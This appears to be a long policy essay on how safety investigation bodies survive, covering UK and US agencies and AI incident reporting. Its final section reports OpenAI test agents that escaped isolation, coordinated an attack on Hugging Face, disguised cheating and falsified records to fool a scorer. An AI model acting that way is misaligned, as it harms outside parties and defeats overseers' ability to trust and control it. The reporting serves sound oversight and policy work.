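The act gave HSSIB's investigators power to enter premises and demand documents. It also created a legal "safe space" for evidence, which bars HSSIB from disclosing what witnesses tell it except in limited circumstances. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a prohibited disclosure commits an offence. Somebody who wants the material for another purpose can ask the High Court, which must weigh the interests of justice against the risk of discouraging future witnesses. American aviation witnesses have far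 less protection, since the NTSB routinely publishes transcripts of its interviews.

HSSIB investigates only a small share of the failures in its field. An air accident investigator can look into nearly every serious crash, but NHS staff record more than two million safety incidents a year, so HSSIB has to choose problems that are likely to recur across many hospitals. HSSIB reports that it published 16 reports containing 20 recommendations in the year to March 2026. As an example of its effect, it says better diagnosis of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, is helping more than 300 additional patients a year get treatment. HSSIB calculated this benefit itself, and other organisations also worked on the problem.

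In July 2025 a government review by Penny Dash, a doctor and NHS manager, recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health care providers and can prosecute them. The government agreed and put the plan in its Health Bill. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), Dash had found that England had too many overlapping safety organisations, and that their investigations produced many recommendations but no tangible improvement. The government argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator.

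The plan kept the ban on sharing protected evidence. Investigators would work behind what Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) called an "internal wall", so that CQC's inspectors could not see that evidence. Critics doubted that this would reassure a nurse deciding whether to admit a mistake. HSSIB (2026) accepted that the move was going ahead but stressed that investigation must stay separate from regulation. CQC was worried too, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*, presumably because its enforcement staff might ask a judge for evidence that its investigators had a duty to withhold.

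Jenkin called the merger "fundamentally wrong", HSJ reported in *Merging watchdog into CQC will ‘destroy’ independence*. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, an MP accused Dash of getting facts wrong and misreading the law. When the bill reached the Commons, MPs from the opposition and the governing Labour Party defended HSSIB, according to James, Llewelyn and colleagues in *Streeting calls on Government to ‘face down’ powerful interests over NHS data*. Others tried to soften the merger, including through an amendment, printed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, that would have put the investigators under a separate committee within CQC.

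The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care confirmed on October 22 that its revised proposals would preserve HSSIB's legal status. The Health Bill had moved to the House of Lords by mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). HSSIB looked safe, although the wider reorganisation was not yet law.

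The critics had the stronger argument about candour, because staff judge a promise of confidentiality partly by who makes it. But Dash's complaint about recommendations remains. HSSIB can require a written response to its recommendations, as the NTSB can from the Secretary of Transportation, but it cannot make anyone carry them out.

### What makes a body last

Political scientists have studied the survival of government agencies more systematically. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) examined federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had ended by 1997. Lewis estimated each agency's chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then, and tested what raised or lowered that chance. Political turnover was one of the main causes. Agencies were more likely to end when their opponents replaced the politicians who had created them.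 In later work, Lewis found that agencies whose design shielded them from presidential control lasted longer.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), by Daniel Carpenter and Lewis, is about how politicians decide that an agency is not worth keeping. In their model, an agency's failures occur at random, and politicians estimate how failure-prone it is from the number they see. The risk of termination rises at first, because politicians need time to collect evidence, and falls later, because the agencies that remain have better records. The data on federal agencies broadly fitted this pattern. The model also allows for pressure on the federal budget, which gives politicians a reason to close an agency they already doubt.

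Under this model, politicians can see an accident investigator's late reports and internal quarrels, but not the accidents it prevented. It may therefore look like a failure in its early years even if it is doing useful work.

The table compares six bodies on the features that might help them last.

| Body | Legal basis | Who pays | Regular work between disasters | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
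| NTSB | Statute | Congress | More than 1,300 new domestic aviation cases a year | Active, with few members |
| INPO | Private organisation | Nuclear companies | Evaluations, training and event reports | Active |
| Chemical Safety Board | Statute | Congress | Roughly 100 accident reports a year, few full investigations | Active, with two members |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Part of API | Oil industry | Audits, accreditation and incident data | Active |
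| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Homeland Security | One review at a time | Members dismissed in 2025 |
| HSSIB | Statute | UK government | Investigations of recurring risks | Merger plan dropped |

A statute helps an investigative body mainly by slowing attempts to close it. Huffman removed all the cyber board's members with a memo. The British government needed Parliament's approval to abolish HSSIB, which gave opponents five months after the bill's publication to change the government's mind. Congress has refused several requests to close the Chemical Safety Board. But a statute did not save the Air Safety Board, which President Roosevelt abolished using reorganisation powers that Congress had given him.

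Money from outside the government protects a body from government budget cuts but makes it depend on whoever pays. INPO's members could cut its funding, although they would risk their insurance and the NRC's goodwill. The oil companies that pay for the Center for Offshore Safety have no comparable reason to keep supporting it if it embarrasses them.

Regular work may matter more than either, because other people come to depend on the body that does it. If the NTSB closed, somebody else would have to investigate several crashes the next day. INPO's accreditation helps plants meet a federal rule, and oil companies need the auditors that the centre approves. The cyber board finished three reviews in about three years. When it closed, the public lost a fourth review, but no company or agency had to change its daily routine.

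An institution's allies need an opportunity to act as well as a reason. HSSIB's supporters included MPs from several parties, who could speak and propose amendments while the bill went through Parliament. Unions and the chemical industry's trade association supported the Chemical Safety Board during the annual budget process. The cyber board had defenders in Congress and among security experts, but they learned of the dismissals too late to prevent them.

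### Famous survivors are a biased sample

The NTSB and INPO are famous partly because they lasted, so they are a biased sample for studying why such institutions succeed. If nine out of ten surviving institutions had a statute, for example, that would suggest a statute helps only if a smaller share of the institutions that closed had one.

Research on government agencies once had this problem. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman took 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 (85 percent) still existed in 1973, which made agencies seem almost immortal. But his method missed every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, which included the short-lived ones, and found that most agencies had ended.

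Nobody has made a similar list of standing learning institutions, and the failures are easy to overlook. The NRC closed its office for operating data in 1999 and split its work among other parts of the agency, even though the office had a budget, a steady supply of reports and a purpose that came directly from the Three Mile Island accident. Few people outside the field remember it. Lewis's results are a useful guide to the odds of closure, but they cover American government agencies of every kind, not private institutes such as INPO or public bodies in Britain.

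How long an institution lasts is also a poor measure of its usefulness. The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted only three years but forced one of the world's largest companies to admit serious failures. The Center for Offshore Safety has lasted about 15 years but lacks the independence that the commission considered essential.

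## Bodies founded before a disaster, from 1915 to the AI safety institutes

When the British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, AI had not caused anything comparable to Three Mile Island or *Deepwater Horizon*. Governments had occasionally acted before a major disaster in other fields. Britain began investigating air accidents because pilots kept dying, one or two at a time, the United States trained epidemiologists because it feared a biological attack, and American scientists asked for oversight of genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone.

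### Britain's air accident inspector

The Royal Aero Club had certified 110 British pilots by the end of 1911, and nine had died. In 1912 the club set up a committee to investigate crashes, and the committee published 26 reports before the First World War, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 37* (2006). Its first report was about a pilot who had probably been thrown onto his controls because he wasn't strapped in. The committee suggested that a belt might have saved him. In April 1914 an army sergeant fell out of his aircraft at about 400 feet, and the committee recommended seat belts again.

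The club could only advise, but the army owned its aircraft and could order changes. After two crashes killed four officers in 1912, a government committee recommended regular inspections, and the War Office set up an inspection department at the end of 1913. From March 1914 the department also had to examine the wreckage of every fatal crash in the Royal Flying Corps, the army's air service.

It is uncertain when the first Inspector of Accidents started. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *AAIB Centenary Conference 14 October 2015* (2015), George Cockburn, a pioneer pilot, was appointed in 1915. Jeff Jefford, who wrote the historical society's account, writes that Cockburn inspected aeroplanes for the army from 1914 but doesn't mention his appointment as Inspector of Accidents. Cockburn's personal file as inspector, held by The National Archives, begins in June 1918. The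 army was already investigating fatal crashes before 1915, but the government had no permanent department solely for accidents until December 1917.

By then crashes were killing hundreds of people a year, with 430 deaths in 380 fatal accidents in Britain in 1917. The new department recorded 2,681 serious accidents in 1918 and investigated the 231 it thought it might learn from. In the first half of that year, the front edge of the wing failed on nine SE5a fighters. After modifications, only one failed this way in the second half. The numbers are small, and the war ended in November, but the investigators had identified a particular fault, and the failures nearly stopped once engineers had dealt with it.

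Cockburn's department collected reports of accidents, investigated them and produced monthly summaries. The flying corps was already circulating similar lessons. Its summary for December 1917, reprinted in Vector's *December 1917* (2015), includes a pilot who crashed after his observer's semaphore hit him on the head. Government inspectors in the aircraft factories did much of the remaining work. When investigators traced several crashes to poor timber in the wings, the inspectors began looking for it and almost eliminated the problem. The department did not need subpoenas, because the government employed the pilots and bought the aircraft.

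In 1919 the department moved to civil aviation, and afterwards it examined military crashes only when the air force's own inquiry could not find the cause. The Air Ministry kept its reports confidential, partly because officials believed witnesses would then speak more frankly. Officials also worried about bad publicity and lawsuits over causes they could not prove.

Investigators could not stop fatal accidents from increasing as the air force grew rapidly. From 1934 to 1938 its flying hours rose from 390,500 to 1,057,400, while fatal accidents rose from 20 to 114, so the rate per flying hour roughly doubled. The air force's inspector general, Edward Ellington, thought the reasons were already well understood. Inexperienced pilots were flying complicated new aircraft, and there were too few experienced officers to supervise them. Another investigation would have added little until the air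 force trained its pilots for longer.

The accident inspectors have nevertheless lasted more than a century. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is now an independent unit within the Department for Transport. It has six teams of inspectors, and its reports do not assign blame.

### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

During the Korean War, American officials feared that an enemy might spread disease deliberately. Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), argued for a corps of specialists who could respond to an outbreak at once. The Public Health Service created the Epidemic Intelligence Service in July 1951, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Origin of the Disease Detectives* (2020). Its first class had 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer. Langmuir and Andrews (1952) titled their paper on the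 new service *Biological Warfare Defense*.

The threat of a biological attack gave Langmuir a strong case for hiring officers the country needed anyway. Polio, influenza and typhoid were already spreading, and an officer who could trace a deliberate outbreak could trace a natural one in much the same way.

In 1955 the service's officers led an effort to trace 260 polio cases to unsafe vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, according to a CDC timeline. They did this by setting up a national system to track the disease. The service was therefore good at recording events and finding their causes, but it did not license vaccines or inspect the factories that made them, so it depended on other officials to act on its findings.

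Ordinary epidemics kept the officers busy whether or not anyone attacked, and the service was still training new officers more than 50 years later. It would have been much easier to close if its only job had been to wait for germ warfare.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. NIH established the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on October 7, according to NORD's *NIH/Recombinant DNA Program*, although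 nobody was known to have been harmed.

The committee wrote safety guidelines, which NIH published in June 1976. Some officials wanted to make them formal regulations, but NIH never did, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). Guidelines were easier to amend as scientists learned more. NIH could also enforce them without a new law, because a university that ignored them risked losing its research grants. Companies that took no NIH money were largely free to ignore them.

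The committee, unlike an accident investigator, did most of its work before an experiment took place. It reviewed proposals in public, and each research institution had its own biosafety committee to oversee its laboratories. When doctors began putting new genes into patients, the committee reviewed those trials too, and NIH collected reports of patients who became seriously ill.

In the mid-1990s the committee began reviewing only unusual gene therapy trials instead of all of them. Brown's *Zooming Through Review* reported that researchers who wanted faster decisions had pressed for the change. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial. NIH then strengthened the committee's oversight, according to Melinda Young. The committee had existed for 25 years without a disaster, and it regained some of its authority only after this death.

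That authority did not last either. In April 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, stopped accepting safety reports on them and closed its national database of gene transfer studies. NIH (2019) argued that researchers also had to send the same documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which happened in no other field of clinical research. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and gave it the broader job of discussing new biotechnologies, which NIH described as a return towards the committee's original purpose.

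Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, saw the change as the loss of the central institution in American scientists' system of self-regulation. The committee had also been the highest level of review for laboratory experiments with unfamiliar risks. NIH could justify the change for gene therapy because the FDA was reviewing the same trials, but the FDA's review of medical treatments does not replace a national review of dangerous laboratory work.

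It is hard to tell whether the committee prevented a disaster. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. Supporters can say that scientists used weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories because the committee's guidelines required it, while critics can say that the bacteria were never very dangerous. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the alarm.

Over the following years, NIH relaxed the rules, allowing more and more experiments with fewer precautions, and no disaster followed. This is better evidence than the absence of an epidemic, and it suggests that the first guidelines were stricter than most experiments needed. It is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which remained under tighter control. But nobody could have known in 1974 which experiments were safe. The early caution slowed researchers down but let them find out gradually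 which ones were.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

As with recombinant DNA, many of the people who raised the alarm over AI were building the technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading researchers in signing a statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute six months later. In its founding document, the institute argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard. It added that only governments could test for some national security threats, because the tests required secret knowledge.

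The institute examines AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Safety organisations around the world use its testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

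In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse. The government also dropped the institute's research on bias and freedom of speech, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded computing equipment worth over £1.5 billion. Its budget is generous for a body of this kind, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

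This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without letting the institute test it first, although it had given American organisations access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from foreign testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute had tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra model before its public release.

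On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan acknowledged that relying on another country's technology was a weakness. The institute regained access through talks with the Americans, but could lose it again in the same way as before.

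*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in Britain's system. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. Parliament could pass a law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have far more trouble obtaining a model that an American company was still using only internally.

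The institute has influence within the government. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted its letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Its experts also wrote in the letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and asked AI companies to work with it, but he did not announce a power to make them do so.

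### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. It was receiving about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget and less than Congress gives the Chemical Safety Board.

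The centre began without an act of Congress. In June 2026 two members of the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a discussion draft of a bill to establish it in law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its existing funding. The centre would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards, but it would not become a regulator. The sponsors had not formally introduced the bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

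Two days before the draft appeared, the White House issued an executive order asking companies for early access to their models. The companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, so American officials can see new models without a law that compels disclosure. But the administration controls this access more than the centre does. According to Politico's sources, the request to hold models back from Britain came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A president who lost interest in testing could leave the centre with little to do.

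### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, while governments were considering how to regulate them. Amazon and Meta joined later. By April 2026, every major developer of the most advanced models except Elon Musk's xAI was a member, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

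In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. If one company finds a way around its safeguards, the others can check whether it works on theirs. United Airlines had no such channel for warning other airlines before the crash of Flight 514.

The agreement resembles INPO's exchange of event reports, but the Forum has no inspectors to check how members respond to warnings, and companies can leave or, like xAI, stay out. Thomas notes that the Forum has no statutory authority or government oversight, and wants Congress to give it binding powers.

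### Testing is not investigating

| Function | British institute | American centre | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect failures | Partly, by testing models | Partly, by testing models | Partly, if members share them |
| Investigate accidents | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | Only if the member agrees |
| Spread lessons | Yes, in published research | Yes, in voluntary guidance | Yes, among members |
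| Inspect practice | Partly: models, but not companies | Partly: models, but not companies | No |
| Follow up on advice | Only with the company's cooperation | Only with the company's cooperation | No power to check |

The government institutes have an advantage over older investigators such as the NTSB, which has to wait for an aircraft to crash. A tester can make a chatbot fail hundreds of times before the public uses it. Each failure is a near miss produced on purpose, with a complete record of what happened, which partly makes up for the lack of accident reports.

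But testers find only the failures they think to look for, in the models they receive. In several of the 2026 breaches, AI agents broke into outside organisations while still being tested by their developers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A government test shortly before release comes too late to prevent such a breach. To learn from one, an investigator would need the developer's internal records and interviews with its staff.

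None of the three bodies can demand either, as the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board can. A company might well cooperate after a serious accident, as Microsoft did with the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it could choose which records to hand over.

In October Narayan promised to look at how organisations might report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the plans included no new regulatory power and put no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

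The lack of legal powers would matter less if the institutes had other leverage over the companies. Cockburn and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee did not need a statute to make people listen, because Cockburn worked for the government that owned the aircraft he investigated and the committee advised the agency that paid for the research. The leading AI developers raise their money privately and do not need a licence from either institute to train a model.

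This is most obvious when a body follows up on its advice. Suppose the British institute finds a flaw in a model's safeguards and the developer promises to fix it. The institute can check the fix by testing the next version, but only if the developer agrees to provide it.

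## AI incidents and the proposed investigation boards

In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. It would review plans for important automated systems, monitor them in use and investigate their failures. No government set one up. In 2020 researchers opened the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm.

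The database's editors cannot investigate the failures they collect. If police arrest the wrong person because of a facial recognition system, an editor can record the arrest but cannot demand the system's test results or interview its engineers. The editors work mainly from news stories, as do those of a similar collection at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, warned that such stories probably cover only a small fraction of AI incidents. Near misses seldom make the news.

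Croxton and colleagues wanted Congress to create a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, the federal agency that writes technical standards, for an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. They chose NIST because it works closely with companies but does not punish them, which is much the same reason the FAA turned to NASA. People who filed reports could give their names to the hub's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else. Congress did not create the hub. States instead wrote the first American reporting rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

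### What developers must report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), presented the law as a way to protect the public while encouraging innovation. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the European Union already had its own rules.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to law enforcement or another authority if people are in imminent danger |
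| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code that most of the leading developers have signed sets the deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

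The two state laws and a third, Illinois's SB 315, share a definition of a "critical safety incident," according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. They point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The lowest threshold is bodily injury, and the highest is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A government would hear about a disaster of that size without a reporting law.

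The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if it happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Researchers often define incidents more broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries, notes that there is no agreed standard definition yet, but it counts near misses too. ASRS would have collected very little if pilots could have reported only crashes.

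SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff raise concerns about catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In aviation, by contrast, a pilot can report to an agency outside the airline. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly's analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that late changes also cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

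### OpenAI and its investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers five days later. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face lost time and money but nobody was hurt, so the breach tested how well existing arrangements handle a serious warning.

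No public agency had the job of finding out what happened. OpenAI investigated itself, with the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers (OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). It also asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them.

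Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published their results on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* sets out the terms of that agreement in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the period they would study, June 26 to July 13. The agreement limited them to seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already said such an investigation should ask. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

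The agreement excluded most of what an NTSB investigator would ask about the company. The three outside investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intruders had got, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine how the agents had come to behave this way in training, or related incidents that began in May. OpenAI addressed some of these questions in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found its training may have accidentally rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. This may be the most useful finding for other developers, but the investigators had no mandate to check it.

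They worked at OpenAI for six days, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied around $400,000 worth of computing through its own AI service. They could not search the company's systems directly and had to ask for whatever they wanted.

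The plan had allowed only two days. On the first visit they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They substantially revised the report after each return. If OpenAI had not chosen to extend the work, the report would have relied on a much narrower sample.

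OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from what they published, though they were free to describe the scope and terms of the work. The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One passage OpenAI removed was about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. For a voluntary exercise it was, because OpenAI let critics of AI safety practices read unedited records of an embarrassing failure within weeks. But because participation was voluntary, the next developer could refuse or allow only a single two-day visit.

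State attorneys general had stronger powers because they can demand documents. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general made their own requests. But their job is to establish whether a company broke the law. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports on a September article in which Arnold and Llerena objected that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

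### Why California did not require a report

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, as saying the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so three of the law's four categories of reportable incident did not apply.

The remaining test was for deception, and in July Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met parts of it. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because a break-in with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass casualties.

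According to the August report, the agents had gone to great lengths to disguise their cheating, and some had falsified parts of their own records. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' stated reason was always to fool an automated scorer, never a person, although Common Dreams described them as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's staff. Lawyers could argue either that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls or that cheating on a test is not deceiving the developer.

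OpenAI would have needed the results of a month-long investigation to know how strong either argument was, but SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that the law requires people to know the answer before they file the report meant to help find it. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. A developer can usually tell within a few days whether any of these has happened.

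*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with each other.

Federal bills differ on the same point. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model led it, so the bill might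 not cover it.

Three weeks before the breach became public, Moran had proposed a better-suited bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about stolen models, threats to public safety, and models that try to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards. The department would have to pass the most serious cases to Congress within 48 hours (PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026)).

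### An exchange, two boards and two blueprints

Several groups proposed remedies in the following months. In August more than 120 organisations backed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a voluntary reporting system for incidents involving AI agents. Its designers want members to preserve nine kinds of evidence after a reportable event, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used, its permissions and any human approvals.

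Frontier developers already had a smaller channel in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members were using the agreement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) named loss of control among the risks that call for timely warnings to the right people. An exchange with a wider membership could also warn the companies that agents attack, such as Hugging Face.

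TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* argues that a list of evidence can keep some events out of the system. If a company never recorded an agent's permissions, nobody can later show that the agent exceeded them. Aviation's ASRS had less of this problem because a pilot could simply describe what happened.

In September Democratic Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. It would be an independent agency that could issue subpoenas but not regulate, and it would run a voluntary, anonymised channel for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them (SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*).

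On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The bill includes rules on members' conflicts of interest and on access to information, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The board could begin an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

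The Institute for Law & AI and GovAI published policy blueprints, not draft legislation. A dash in the table means that the published summaries of a proposal don't specify that point.

| | Findings exchange | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | Institute for Law & AI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Private and voluntary | Independent federal agency | Board inside CISA | Expert federal body | Independent investigators |
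| Subpoena power | None | Yes | — | Yes | — |
| Trigger | A reportable event | Major cyber incidents | Major cyber incidents, after a majority vote | Clear triggers in law | Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses |
| Near-miss channel | Modelled on ASRS | Voluntary and anonymised | — | — | Mandatory reporting |
| Protection of reporters | — | Anonymity | — | Legal protection for some confidential information | Trial "safe harbours" for early, candid reports |
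| Publication | — | Public findings and recommendations | — | A public account of what happened | Lessons shared across the industry |
| Follow-up | No power to compel | — | No power to enforce | — | Required repair plans and later checks |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary scheme | Introduced, not law | Introduced, not law | Proposal | Proposal |

GovAI's other recommendations would extend reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and specify which data developers must keep. GovAI is the only one of the five to make follow-up a central demand. The summaries of the two bills do not mention a duty to respond to the board's recommendations, like the Secretary of Transportation's duty to respond to the NTSB within 90 days. Without one, a company could quietly set aside the board's advice, as McDonnell Douglas and the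 FAA did with the NTSB's advice on the DC-10.

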